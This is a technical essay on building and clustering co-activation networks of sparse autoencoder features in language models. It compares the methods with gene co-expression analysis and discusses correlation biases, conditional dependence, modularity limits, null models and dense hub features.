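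Lovell and colleagues recommend replacing correlation with a measure of whether two quantities stay in proportion. The measure is the variance of $\log(x/y)$ divided by the variance of $\log x$. But the logarithm of zero is undefined, and they say there is no simple general remedy for zeros, so the measure is of little use for features. An analyst could instead check the result on an SAE that has a threshold and no fixed number of active features, like those in Gemma Scope. Such dictionaries can have the opposite bias. If half of all tokens activated 20 features and the other half 62, unrelated features would gain about 0.34 bits of PMI because they would all be more likely to activate on the tokens with 62 active features.

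Finally, correlation can depend on how active a gene is. Wang, Hicks and Hansen (2022), in *Addressing the mean-correlation relationship in co-expression analysis*, report that highly expressed genes are more likely to have high correlations in both tissue and single-cell data. Data on which proteins physically interact do not show this pattern, which suggests it is a technical bias. As a result, researchers may miss genes with low expression, including many transcription factors. The same bias can distort comparisons between conditions. Farahbod and Pavlidis (2018), in *Differential coexpression in human tissues*, found that between 3% and 32% of links were specific to one tissue, but differences in average expression confounded much of this apparent specificity.

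For features, part of the bias follows from the formulas. The maximum phi for a feature of density 0.001 is 1 with a partner of the same density, 0.31 with a partner of density 0.01, and 0.09 with a partner of density 0.1. A network built from phi will tend to group features of similar density, whatever they represent. PMI instead favours rare pairs, because its maximum is 10 bits for two features of density 0.001 and 3.3 bits for two of density 0.1. Comparing each pair with random pairs of the same densities is fairer. Shilov and colleagues did something similar for neurons, using z-scores.

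### Conditional dependence

The main alternative to cleaning the data is to link features by conditional dependence, the association that remains after accounting for the others. With a single other feature $k$, the usual measure is the partial correlation:

$$r_{ij \cdot k} = \frac{r_{ij} - r_{ik}\,r_{jk}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{ik}^2)(1 - r_{jk}^2)}}$$

In the code-and-prose example, suppose the dictionary also contains a feature that is active on every code token and has a correlation of 0.229 with each of the original two features. The product of these two correlations is 0.053, the same as the correlation between the original features. Their partial correlation controlling for the code feature is therefore exactly 0, which removes the spurious link without anyone having to label the documents.

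This works only if the dictionary represents the confounder well. If the third feature were active on a random half of the code tokens, the partial correlation would be 0.036, about two-thirds of the original. If no feature represented the confounder, the correlation would stay the same. Parsana and colleagues found that hidden confounders produced false links in conditional-dependence networks as well as in WGCNA. Dictionaries probably represent confounders better than gene tables do, because many of their features respond to things that confound an analysis, such as the language or format of the text.

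With thousands of features, the analyst has to account for all the others at once. *Introduction to correlation networks* describes the standard approach, which uses the precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance matrix. An entry of zero means that the two features have no linear dependence given all the others. Estimating the whole matrix is impractical for a large dictionary, but *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* (2006) shows that one can work on each node separately. The method, now often called nodewise LASSO, predicts each feature from the rest while penalising the use of many predictors:

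$$\min_{\beta_i} \ \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \Big(x_{it} - \sum_{j \neq i} \beta_{ij}\,x_{jt}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j \neq i} |\beta_{ij}|$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens. The penalty sets most of the coefficients $\beta_{ij}$ to exactly zero, and the features with non-zero coefficients are the neighbours of feature $i$. The 2006 paper proves that this method recovers the right network with enough data if the network is sparse and the variables follow a multivariate normal distribution.

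*Preliminary results on building graphs from SAEs* applied the method to the dictionary of about 131,000 features for Gemma 2 27B. It selected candidate neighbours for each feature by ordinary correlation, then ran the LASSO on those candidates, and kept a link between two features only if the LASSO selected each as a neighbour of the other. The researcher repeated this on 30 random samples of web text. Each repeat had a matching null trial, which shuffled every feature's activations separately to destroy any relationship between features.

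| Resamples in which the link appeared | Links found | Links expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 204,609 | 196,273 |
| At least 2 | 57,047 | 1,981 |
| At least 3 | 31,429 | 110 |
| At least 5 | 15,165 | 1 |
| At least 10 | 5,286 | 0 |
| All 30 | 302 | 0 |

In the first row, about 96% of the links that appeared at least once could be noise, even though the method had screened the candidates and required both features to agree. Requiring links to appear at least twice reduces the expected share of false links to 3.5%.

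The 302 links that appeared every time connect just 227 features, fewer than one in 500. The largest connected group has 98 features. A few smaller groups have clear grammatical themes, such as possessive pronouns, forms of "to be", and "which", "who" or "that" followed by a verb. Many tiny groups seem to consist of near-duplicate features. Community detection divided the largest group into less tidy clusters, including some that mix technical jargon, legal language and code.

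The researcher presents this as a proof of concept and lists several caveats. Feature activations do not follow a normal distribution, so the result is not a true precision matrix. The first step relies on correlation, so the method can only remove links from a correlation network and cannot find links that correlation misses. Each resample had only one null trial, and several settings still need proper testing. Stability across samples of the same dataset doesn't show that the features faithfully describe the model.

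Another problem with the null trials is that shuffling each feature separately removes every association, including any that comes from the mixture of texts. The two independent features in the code-and-prose example would coincide twice as often in the real data as in the shuffled data, so with enough tokens they would pass a simple test of this kind. The LASSO step might remove their link, but if it didn't, the null trials wouldn't reveal the failure. Shuffling activations only among tokens from the same type of document would be a stricter comparison.

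The later workshop paper, *Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features*, addresses some of these concerns. It selects candidates by their support (the tokens on which they are active) rather than by correlation. It also compares general web text with a specialised biology corpus, and finds some structure common to both and some specific to each. Neither raw correlations nor similar decoder directions explain the networks well. The common structure is the more promising place to look for functional units, since a link that appears in both corpora is less likely to come from the mixture of texts in one corpus.

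Conditional dependence can be worse than plain correlation for finding modules, because it weakens the links between redundant features. In the earlier four-feature example, A and B had a correlation of 0.9, and C had a correlation of 0.8 with both. After accounting for B, the partial correlation between A and C is only 0.31. The more redundant a group is, the better its members predict one another, and the weaker the remaining links between them become. A LASSO may also keep one of several near-duplicates and drop the rest.

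Controlling for other features can also create associations. If two independent features each have density 0.1 and a third is active exactly when at least one of them is, the first two have a partial correlation of −0.9 after controlling for the third. This happens because, on any token where the third is active, if one of the first two is absent, the other must be present. Broad features that cover several narrower ones are quite plausible in a dictionary. Despite its faults, screening by correlation would prevent this error, because the two independent features would not become candidates for a link.

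### Filtering out generic features

Another approach is to remove unwanted features before building the network. Winnicki and colleagues wanted a map of biology concepts without generic features, such as those for punctuation. They used contrastive filtering, which keeps features more characteristic of a target text than of comparison texts. The target was a biology textbook, and the comparisons were textbooks on world history and geology. A feature that is equally active in all three probably has little to do with biology.

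The filter has two stages. The first discards features that are rarely active in the biology book, ranks the rest by how specific they are to biology and how concentrated they are in particular parts of the book, and keeps the top 30,000. In the second, an automated judge examines sentences that activate each feature and decides whether the feature's concept is visible in them, belongs to biology, and is distinctive compared with the other books. Winnicki and colleagues then link the remaining features by Jaccard similarity, using four window sizes.

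| Window | Share of link weight between features from the same chapter |
|---|---|
| Sentence | 87% |
| Paragraph | 81% |
| Subchapter | 58% |
| Chapter | 23% |

Wide windows mix topics here, as they did with code and prose. The high figures for sentences and paragraphs are less impressive than they look, because the filter favoured features that concentrate in particular chapters and subchapters. Winnicki and colleagues acknowledge that they used chapter and subchapter information in the filtering, although they didn't use chapter labels to build the links.

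Filtering also leaves some accidental associations. One link joined a feature for "yellow" to a feature for national parks, mostly because of sentences about Yellowstone. Winnicki and colleagues compare sentences that activate both features with sentences that activate only one, which shows that the link concerns a place name and not a colour. This makes the label more accurate but doesn't remove the link from the network.

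A larger concern is that a contrastive filter would discard many of the general-purpose features that a model uses on every subject. The most stable groups in *Preliminary results on building graphs from SAEs* were grammatical, and the filter would remove most of them, since history and geology books both use possessive pronouns. It would also remove most features that help a model copy an earlier word, which Hoang and colleagues showed to be necessary for their tasks. Contrastive filtering is therefore better suited to mapping what a model represents about one subject than to finding functional units.

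## Thresholds, resolution and the number of modules

Even with a sound measure of co-activation, an analyst has to choose the settings that determine how many modules appear. Li and colleagues set their algorithm to find two groups, and then three. Most other methods don't take the number of modules as an input, but their settings determine it indirectly.

### One network, several answers

Suppose a network has six features in three pairs: two for Python code, two for JavaScript and two for mathematics. Features in the same pair have a correlation of 0.9. The Python features have a correlation of 0.7 with the JavaScript features, and the mathematics features have a correlation of 0.4 with all four code features. Depending on the settings, an analyst can get any of three answers:

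| Setting | Three pairs | Code and mathematics | One module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge cut-off on the correlation | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Soft-threshold power, with γ at 0.1 | 7 to 21 | 3 to 6 | 1 or 2 |
| Tree-cut height, at power 6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.999 |
| Resolution parameter γ, at power 6 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

The method in the top row links two features if their correlation exceeds the cut-off and treats each connected group as a module. The tree in the third row uses topological overlap, as WGCNA does, and the rows with γ use the Constant Potts Model. With γ still at 0.1, every feature is its own module at powers above 21.

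The minimum module size also affects the number of modules. With a minimum of three features, the settings in the "three pairs" column would produce no modules, and all six features would go into the grey bin. The settings in the next column would keep the code module and discard the mathematics module.

We can't choose between the columns from the correlations alone, but an intervention might help. If ablating all four code features harmed the model's performance on Python no more than ablating only the two Python features, the pair would be the better unit for that behaviour.

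### The scale-free criterion

WGCNA has a rule for choosing the soft-threshold power. Zhang and Horvath proposed it and called it the scale-free topology criterion. A network is scale-free if the fraction of nodes with connectivity $k$ follows a power law:

$$p(k) \propto k^{-\alpha}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \log p(k) = c - \alpha \log k$$

Most nodes in such a network have weak connections and a few have very strong ones, so plotting the fraction of nodes against connectivity on logarithmic axes gives a straight line. For each candidate power, the analyst calculates every node's connectivity, sorts the nodes into bins, and regresses the log of the fraction in each bin on the log of its connectivity. The analyst then chooses the lowest power at which $R^2$ reaches about 0.8 and the slope is negative. A higher power would weaken moderate correlations more than the fit requires.

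The argument for the rule is partly biological. Horvath's lecture slides, *Network Construction "A General Framework for Weighted Gene Co-Expression Network Analysis"*, describe approximate scale-free topology as a fundamental property of networks such as protein interactions and the web. Such networks tolerate losing random nodes but are vulnerable to losing their hubs. If real gene networks have this shape, a power that produces it should bring the estimated network closer to the real one. The rule also discourages analysts from trying different powers until they like the modules.

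A poor fit can also be informative. According to the *WGCNA package FAQ*, if the fit stays below 0.8 at reasonable powers and the average connectivity remains in the hundreds, some samples probably differ from the rest in a way that affects large groups of genes. A corpus that is half code and half prose has this problem, so a poor fit could be a useful warning of such a mixture in feature networks.

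The biological argument has two weaknesses: real networks may not be scale-free, and the regression is a poor test of whether they are. In *How Scale-Free are Biological Networks and Whether it Matters*, Khanin and Wit estimated the best power law for several biological networks and compared the predicted and observed numbers of nodes at each connectivity. The networks were not consistent with power laws. They criticise the usual practice of drawing a line through points on logarithmic axes, noting that "Fitting a line does not make the points follow it!" They also point out that a network can have hubs, short paths and many weakly connected nodes without being scale-free.

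In *Scale-free networks are rare*, Broido and Clauset (2019) tested 928 networks from biology, technology, society and other areas. They fitted a power law to the most connected nodes in each network, tested whether it was plausible, and compared it with four alternatives. Only 4% of the networks met their strictest standard, and 49% showed no evidence, even indirect, of being scale-free. A log-normal distribution, which can also have a long tail, fitted at least as well as the power law in 88% of cases. Among biological networks, 63% showed no evidence of being scale-free. That figure includes many networks of fungal growth, which were unlikely to be scale-free, but removing these from the whole collection raised the share meeting the strictest standard only from 4% to 5%.

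This conclusion is disputed. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) argues that standard tests can wrongly reject a power law, and finds that many networks have the pattern expected of finite scale-free networks. Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, suggests that clearer terminology would settle much of the controversy. Broido and Clauset also excluded networks that averaged more than $\sqrt{n}$ links per node, where $n$ is the number of nodes. For 16,384 features the limit would be 128, so their results don't directly apply to a WGCNA network in which almost every pair of features has some connection.

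The regression is a weak test however that dispute is resolved. Suppose the connectivities follow an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail and is not scale-free. With ten equal bins starting at zero, regressing log frequency on the log of each bin's midpoint gives an $R^2$ of 0.85 whatever the average connectivity, so such a network would pass the usual test.

The biological argument is even weaker for features, because nobody has a strong reason to expect a dictionary to be scale-free. Since the highest possible phi between two features depends on their densities, a good fit might reflect only uneven densities across the dictionary. Langfelder told a user in the forum thread *WGCNA configured network of low scale-free topology fit* that $R^2$ doesn't indicate how far to trust correlations between eigengenes and traits. It seems best to use the criterion as a check for mixed samples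 and to choose the power in some other way.

### Two gene studies

*Identification of trait-associated microRNA modules in liver transcriptome of pig* (Pareek, Sachajko and colleagues, 2024) grouped 94 microRNAs, short molecules that regulate genes, using liver samples from 12 pigs. No power reached an $R^2$ of 0.8, so the researchers took 18 from the WGCNA documentation and found ten modules of 3 to 20 microRNAs. The pigs belonged to two breeds and ate two diets, which may be the kind of difference the FAQ warns about.

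A high power makes some sense with so few samples. With 12 samples, two unrelated microRNAs will have a correlation beyond ±0.58 about 5% of the time, and raising 0.58 to the power of 18 reduces it to about 0.00005. But the documentation bases its fallback power on the number of samples, so the chosen power doesn't reflect the structure of the network. This rule is little help in choosing a power for a feature network built from millions of tokens.

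Wang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Modular-Based Synergetic Mechanisms of Jasminoidin and Ursodeoxycholic Acid in Cerebral Ischemia Therapy*, built separate gene networks for mice given one of two stroke drugs or both. They chose each power to get a fit close to 0.8, which gave 10 and 16 for the single drugs and 20 for the combination. They then compared the modules to find those that responded to treatment.

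| Treatment | Power | Connection strength for a correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Jasminoidin | 10 | 0.107 |
| Ursodeoxycholic acid | 16 | 0.028 |
| Both | 20 | 0.012 |

The same correlation therefore counts about nine times as much in the jasminoidin network as in the combination network. Some modules may have looked specific to one treatment only because the networks used different powers. A researcher comparing a language model before and after fine-tuning could make the same mistake by fitting a separate power to each version. They could avoid it by repeating the comparison at several powers, each time using the same power for both versions.

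### Modules in random networks

Community detection doesn't need the scale-free criterion, but it can find modules in random networks. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, studied networks in which every pair of nodes has the same chance of a link, so there are no real modules. In one example with 200 nodes and a 2% chance of each link, the best division typically had seven modules with about 36 internal links each. Modules of the same size chosen at random would have about eight internal links each.

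This happens because there are so many ways to divide a network. Almost any particular division of a random network looks unremarkable, but a few will enclose far more links than average by luck, and an algorithm that maximises modularity searches for exactly these. For $n$ nodes with an average of $d$ links each, the researchers give an approximate formula for the highest modularity:

$$Q_{\text{random}} \approx \left(1 - \frac{2}{\sqrt{n}}\right)\left(\frac{2}{d}\right)^{2/3}$$

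For 16,384 features with ten links each, this gives a modularity of 0.34. Fortunato and Barthélemy note in *Resolution limit in community detection* that researchers usually take a modularity above 0.3 or 0.4 as a clear sign of modules. Hubs make little difference. The formula that Guimerà and colleagues give for one kind of random scale-free network yields 0.33 for the same number of features and links. A modularity score from a feature network is therefore hard to interpret without the score from a comparable random network.

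### Small modules in large networks

Maximising modularity can also merge modules that are clearly separate. Merging two groups raises the score whenever the link strength between them exceeds the amount expected by chance:

$$e_{12} > \frac{d_1 d_2}{2m}$$

Here $e_{12}$ is the total strength of the links between the two groups, $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the groups' total connectivities, and $2m$ is the total connectivity of the whole network. Enlarging the network lowers the expected amount and makes a merger more likely.

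The six-feature network shows the effect. At a power of 6, the links between the Python and JavaScript pairs have a total strength of 0.471, compared with 0.573 expected by chance, so the pairs stay separate. Adding two features for cooking recipes, which have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and none with the other six, lowers the expected strength to 0.457. The best division then puts Python and JavaScript in one module, even though the links between the code features haven't changed.

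Fortunato and Barthélemy showed that in an unweighted network with $L$ links, maximizing modularity can merge two modules joined by a single link when each has fewer than about $\sqrt{L/2}$ internal links, even if all the nodes within each module are connected to each other. In a ring of 30 such modules with five nodes each, modularity is 0.876 when the modules are kept separate and 0.888 when they are merged in pairs.

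The table below applies these formulas to an unweighted network of 16,384 features.

| Average links per feature | Modularity of a random network | Largest fully connected groups that merge over one link |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.62 | 16 features |
| 10 | 0.34 | 20 features |
| 20 | 0.21 | 24 features |

Adding links lowers the modularity expected by chance but worsens the resolution limit. At any of these densities, maximising modularity could hide a group as small as the six neurons that Shilov and colleagues found in Llama. Much larger groups can merge if they have more links to each other. When Fortunato and Barthélemy maximised modularity again within each module of a yeast gene-regulation network, the nine modules split into 57. In the nervous system of a small worm, four modules split into 15.

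*Identifying network communities with a high resolution* (2007) points out that a single accidental link between two small communities can prevent modularity optimization from separating them. Even a carefully screened feature network will probably contain some accidental links.

*The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* (Good, de Montjoye and Clauset, 2009) shows that the resolution limit can disappear in a weighted network if the links between modules are spread thinly over many pairs instead of concentrated in a few. A soft-thresholded network could have links like this, but one with a hard cut-off probably doesn't. The Constant Potts Model avoids the limit because γ stays fixed as the network grows, so adding the recipe features wouldn't change how the code features are grouped. But the analyst must still choose γ, and a single value may suit tightly linked modules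 but not loosely linked ones.

### Many divisions with almost the same score

Even when the division with the highest modularity is the right one, an algorithm may not find it, and finding it gets harder as the number of modules grows. Good and colleagues considered a network with $k$ modules of similar size and few links between them. Wrongly merging two of these modules lowers modularity by at most $2/k^2$, and there are at least $2^{k-1}$ ways to combine modules. With 20 modules, one wrong merger lowers modularity by at most 0.005. With 100 modules, which is plausible for a dictionary of 16,000 features, the reduction is at most 0.0002, and there are at least $2^{99}$ (about $6 \times 10^{29}$) combinations.

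Competing divisions can disagree mostly about their largest modules, which matters more than disagreement about the smallest ones. Good and colleagues found this in the 482-node, 1,223-link metabolic network of the bacterium that causes syphilis. They collected many high-scoring divisions, kept the nine largest modules in each, and merged the rest into one group. This reduced the average difference between the divisions by only 0.05%, compared with 13% in a random network whose nodes had the same numbers of links.

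A researcher who ablated a large module of features from one run of Leiden might therefore be testing a group that the next run would not produce. Good and colleagues expect other methods to have similar problems. They say that degeneracy is usually worse in weighted networks, including many dense ones that escape the resolution limit. Raising the resolution parameter helps a little, but no one knows how to identify its correct value without an outside definition of a module.

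Modularity scores are also misleading for comparing networks of different sizes. The highest possible score tends to rise with the number of modules, so a wider dictionary could score higher than a narrow one without being more clearly organised.

### Four methods on Llama and OLMo

*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) shows how much the choice of method can matter in language models. Fernando and Guitchounts analysed Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 E4B and three training stages of OLMo 3 7B, whose developers released intermediate versions. They used individual coordinates of the residual stream as nodes, not dictionary features. They recorded activations at the last token of 1,000 text samples, correlated every pair of coordinates, and kept the 20 strongest links for each one, whether positive or negative. Leiden with the Constant Potts Model then found between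 6 and 87 communities per layer.

They tested whether a layer amplifies coordinates that link several communities more than coordinates whose links stay within one. For each coordinate, they calculated how evenly its links were spread across communities and how strongly a small change to it affected the layer's output. They compared the 10% of coordinates with the most evenly spread links to the 10% with the least, then repeated the comparison with three other ways of finding communities. The table gives the number of layers, out of 32, that amplified the linking coordinates significantly more.

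| Method | OLMo, untrained | OLMo, part-trained | OLMo, trained | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoMap, based on random walks | 0 | 3 | 4 | 15 |
| Leiden with modularity, γ = 1 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Leiden with modularity, γ = 2 | 0 | 9 | 12 | 3 |
| Leiden with the Constant Potts Model | 0 | 14 | 24 | 16 |

With all four methods, the effect is absent before training and appears in more layers as OLMo trains. The number of layers varies greatly between methods. In Llama, the effect appears in half the layers under one method and in a single layer under another. The ranking of the methods also changes between models. InfoMap finds the fewest significant layers in trained OLMo but the second most in Llama.

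Fernando and Guitchounts say that the choice of algorithm affects the pattern's scale but not its shape. This seems fair for OLMo, but the result looks less secure for Llama, where only one layer is significant under standard modularity. They say they chose the Constant Potts Model because its divisions were stable, but it also gave the largest effects.

A model's architecture can produce meaningful-looking communities before the model has learned anything. Fernando and Guitchounts tested whether the communities captured more of each layer's effect on small changes than random groups of the same sizes did. In untrained OLMo, the communities captured more in all 32 layers, and by a wider margin than in any trained model. The researchers recommend reporting results for an untrained model whenever possible. For a feature network, this would mean training a dictionary on a randomly initialised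 model and running the same analysis.

### Sweeps, consensus and null models

An analyst can depend less on any one setting by sweeping through many, as Shilov and colleagues did with six resolutions for Llama neurons. In the six-feature network at a power of 6, the division into code and mathematics holds while γ varies 29-fold, from 0.0041 to 0.118. The division into three pairs holds over a 4.5-fold range. A wide range is some evidence for a division, but its width depends on the other settings. At a power of 12, the same two ranges would be 825-fold and 20-fold. The pairs' narrower range also doesn't make them wrong, since a module can have real parts. A sweep is most useful for producing candidate modules at several scales, which the analyst can then test by intervention.

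Fortunato and Barthélemy recommend running the algorithm separately on each module to look for smaller ones inside it. They caution that this isn't entirely safe, because each run ignores the module's links to the rest of the network. The procedure also needs a stopping rule, since maximising modularity can divide even a random group.

Consensus clustering addresses the problem of many near-equal divisions. The analyst runs the algorithm $R$ times with different random seeds, and preferably on different samples of text, then calculates how often each pair of features ends up in the same module:

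$$C_{ij} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \delta\big(c_i^{(r)}, c_j^{(r)}\big)$$

Clustering the features by $C_{ij}$ gives modules that reflect what the runs have in common. Good and colleagues suggest this general approach of combining many solutions. They found that high-scoring divisions disagree about many properties but not all, so the runs should share some structure that clustering can recover. Pairs with intermediate values identify features whose membership is uncertain. But consensus cannot correct an error that every run shares. If the resolution limit merges Python with JavaScript each time, $C_{ij}$ will be 1 for those features, so the runs should also use different resolutions and ideally different algorithms.

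Analysts need a null model to tell whether there are any modules to find, because sweeps and consensus can't show this. Guimerà and colleagues argue that researchers should always compare a network's modularity with that of a random network. The random network should preserve each node's connectivity, so that hubs alone can't make the real network look unusually modular. For unweighted links, an analyst can repeatedly pick two links, A–B and C–D, and replace them with A–D and C–B. Every node keeps its number of links, but any modules gradually disappear. The analyst then runs the full procedure on many such networks, including any search for the best resolution, and checks whether the real network scores higher.

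Correlation networks pass this test too easily. If A has a correlation of 0.9 with B, and B has a correlation of 0.9 with C, then A and C must have a correlation of at least 0.62. Correlation networks therefore contain many closed triangles, and rewiring breaks most of them. A real network could pass for this reason alone, or because its corpus mixes code with prose. A second null, built by shuffling activations within each type of document and recomputing the network, preserves the effect of the mixture and any triangles that result from it. A feature network should beat both nulls before anyone counts its modules.

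## Hub features

A hub is a node with unusually many or unusually strong connections. The rewired null model keeps every node's connectivity, so comparing a network with it can't show whether the hubs are meaningful. In a feature network, the hubs may just be the features that are active most often. Some of these features have a real function in the model, but they can still distort the modules around them.

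### Total and within-module connectivity

A node's total connectivity is the sum of all its adjacencies, the $k_i$ in the formula for topological overlap. Its within-module connectivity counts only the links to other members of its own module, $c(i)$:

$$k_i^{\text{in}} = \sum_{j \neq i,\ j \in c(i)} a_{ij}$$

A third measure, the participation coefficient, describes how a node's links are spread among modules:

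$$P_i = 1 - \sum_{s} \left(\frac{k_{is}}{k_i}\right)^2$$

$k_{is}$ is the strength of node $i$'s links to module $s$. $P$ is 0 for a node whose links all stay in one module and 0.75 for a node that divides its links equally among four modules. *Frequency-specific network topologies in the resting human brain* gives the usual labels. A hub is provincial if $P$ is at most 0.30, a connector if $P$ is between 0.30 and 0.75, and kinless if $P$ is above 0.75.

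Geneticists became interested in hubs partly because experiments in yeast, flies and worms found that hub proteins tend to be essential for survival. Hubs can also help shorten a list of thousands of genes to a few worth testing. But Langfelder, Mischel and Horvath (2013) say in *When Is Hub Gene Selection Better than Standard Meta-Analysis?* that hubs are often not important, and that analysts of co-expression networks should look for hubs within a relevant module instead of across the whole network.

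They tested this on lung cancer survival, chemical changes to DNA with age, and cholesterol in mice. In each case they ranked genes or DNA sites by total connectivity, by membership in the module most related to the trait, and by direct association with the trait, without using the network. They then checked how many of the top entries belonged to a category that earlier research had tied to the trait, such as cell-division genes for cancer survival. Module membership did best in all three cases, and total connectivity gave the least informative lists. However, direct association was better in two of the three cases at finding genes whose association with the trait would hold up in new data.

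This pattern makes sense if a module's hubs are its most typical members, which are a good guide to what the module is about but not necessarily the members that matter most. Langfelder and colleagues add that a transcription factor that regulates the module may be a better target for follow-up than any of its hubs. *ComHub*, which presents a method for finding the regulators that control the most genes, reports that WGCNA's hub ranking correlated negatively with the known answer on human expression data.

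### How density creates hubs

Suppose one feature is active on half of all tokens, and an unrelated feature is active on 0.1% of them. In a million tokens, they will coincide about 500 times by chance. Two features that are each active on 0.1% of tokens, and each active on half the tokens where the other is, will also coincide about 500 times.

| Pair | Shared tokens | Expected by chance | Phi | PMI (bits) |
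|---|---|---|---|---|
| Densities 0.5 and 0.001, unrelated | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Densities 0.001 and 0.001, together half the time | 500 | 1 | 0.50 | 9.0 |

A network built from raw counts would give the two pairs the same link. If all features were independent, with densities $p_i$, the expected connectivity over $N$ tokens would be

$$k_i = N\,p_i \sum_{j \neq i} p_j$$

The sum is nearly the same for every feature, so ranking features by connectivity would just rank them by density.

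Hubs of this kind can also raise the topological overlap between unrelated features by giving them shared neighbours. Suppose an analyst links every pair of features that coincides at least 100 times in a million tokens. A feature of density 0.5 would then have a link to practically every feature with a density well above 0.0002. If two unrelated features were each linked to the same five dense features and to nothing else, their topological overlap would be 5/6, or 0.83, far higher than the 0.475 for the strongly correlated features A and B in the earlier example.

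The clustering method can correct for this in one case, when modularity is applied to raw counts with no cut-off. Modularity then subtracts a chance term, $k_i k_j / 2m$, that is almost exactly $N p_i p_j$, the number of coincidences that density alone would produce. The Constant Potts Model subtracts the same amount for every pair, so it does not correct for density.

Phi avoids the problem for rare features, since its maximum between a feature with a density of 0.5 and one with a density of 0.001 is only 0.03. But a feature's connectivity can then reflect the size of its module. In an unsigned network with a power of 6, a member of a loose module of 1,000 features with correlations of 0.5 has a within-module connectivity of 15.6, compared with 4.8 for a member of a tight module of ten features with correlations of 0.9. Jonathan Power and colleagues argued in 2013 that a brain region's degree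 (its number of connections) may likewise reflect the size of its community rather than its importance. In a feature network, every feature in a large module of code features could outrank every feature in a small but influential module.

The participation coefficient doesn't fully solve this. Pedersen, Omidvarnia and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reducing the influence of intramodular connectivity in participation coefficient* that it also depends on the size and connectedness of a node's module, and they propose a corrected version. High density can also inflate the coefficient. With 20 equal-sized modules, a dense feature linked equally to everything would have a $P$ of 0.95 and would look like a kinless hub.

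### Multifunctional genes

Gillis and Pavlidis (2011), in *The Impact of Multifunctional Genes on "Guilt by Association" Analysis*, measured how much this kind of bias can inflate the apparent success of methods that predict a gene's functions from its neighbours in a network. Genes with many functions also tend to have more connections, so an algorithm can score well by assigning every function to the hubs, without using information about which genes are connected to which.

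To test this, they made a single list of genes ordered by degree and used it to predict every function in the Gene Ontology, a standard catalogue of gene functions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the list scored an average of 0.63 for a network of human protein interactions, while a sophisticated algorithm that used the whole network scored 0.70. For one co-expression network, the list scored 0.54 and the algorithm 0.59. Across the human datasets, degree alone accounted for roughly half to two-thirds of the performance.

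A high score could also be weaker evidence than a lower one. Gillis and Pavlidis scored two groups of genes in a real network and in 1,000 random networks where every gene kept its number of connections. One group scored 0.67 in the real network, and fewer than one in 1,000 random networks did as well. The other scored 0.78, but about 3.5% of the random networks matched it because its genes had so many connections. *Progress and challenges in the computational prediction of gene function using networks* (Pavlidis, Gillis and colleagues, 2012) describes predictions of the second kind as usually correct but generic.

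A second study, *"Guilt by Association" Is the Exception Rather Than the Rule* (Gillis and Pavlidis, 2012), looked at individual links. An artificial network of 23 links among 45 genes predicted gene functions at least as well as a mouse network of 4.5 million links. The 23 links were chosen because the genes they joined shared the most functions. The links most informative about function were less likely to involve hubs. When the researchers removed half the links in a yeast network, starting with those of the best-connected genes, predictions were about as good as before, but the network no longer looked scale-free. Protein complexes were an exception. Their members are densely connected to one another, and networks identify them well.

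Dense features could be misleading in the same way as multifunctional genes. If a module contains a few features that are active on a third of all tokens, ablating it would disturb almost any output, so the module might seem to be involved in translation, arithmetic and refusal. Random comparison groups therefore need to match a module's activity as well as its size.

### What dense features represent

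Some of the functions attributed to gene hubs may reflect how much researchers have studied them. The concern with dense features is different: they may be by-products of training the dictionary. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) investigated this in Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They counted a feature as dense if it was active on more than 10% of tokens.

They trained an SAE on layer 25 and identified the subspace spanned by its dense features. They then removed that subspace from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense features, though it should have had them if training created them regardless of the data. Removing the subspace of an equal number of less dense features did not have this effect, and the result held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 features. Longer training also didn't reduce the number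 of dense features. This is good evidence that dense features reflect something in the model's activations, although it doesn't show that each of them represents a single meaningful thing.

Most of the densest features come in antipodal pairs, whose members have nearly opposite directions. To find the pairs, Sun and colleagues gave each feature a score:

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\ \big[\mathrm{sim}(e_i, e_j)\cdot \mathrm{sim}(d_i, d_j)\big]$$

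Here $e$ and $d$ are encoder and decoder vectors, and $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity, which is −1 for opposite directions. Two opposite features score close to 1 because both similarities are close to −1. Most features active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. An SAE's strengths can't be negative, so it needs two entries to represent a single line, one for each direction.

An analyst using a signed network or raw co-activation counts might put the two halves of one of these pairs in different modules, even though they represent one variable. Suppose the halves have densities of 0.5 and 0.4 and are never active together, so their phi is −0.82. At a power of 6, an unsigned network gives them a strong link of 0.30, while a signed network gives them almost none.

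Sun and colleagues sorted the features they could explain into six classes:

| Class | What the features track | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Correlation with position |
| Context-binding | The main idea of the current passage, which varies between texts | Steering |
| Nullspace | Directions that barely affect the next token directly; some regulate confidence | Ablation |
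| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | Tokens the feature promotes or suppresses |
| Meaningful-word | Whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Correlation with part of speech |
| PCA | The direction of greatest variation in the activations | Similarity of directions |

The nullspace class includes the clearest case of a dense feature with a function. Ablating one pair of nullspace features lowered the entropy of the model's output, concentrating its predictions on fewer tokens. The effect shrank when the researchers froze the scaling factor in the model's normalisation step, which suggests that the model uses the pair's direction to adjust its confidence through that step. Other nullspace features had a negligible effect on entropy.

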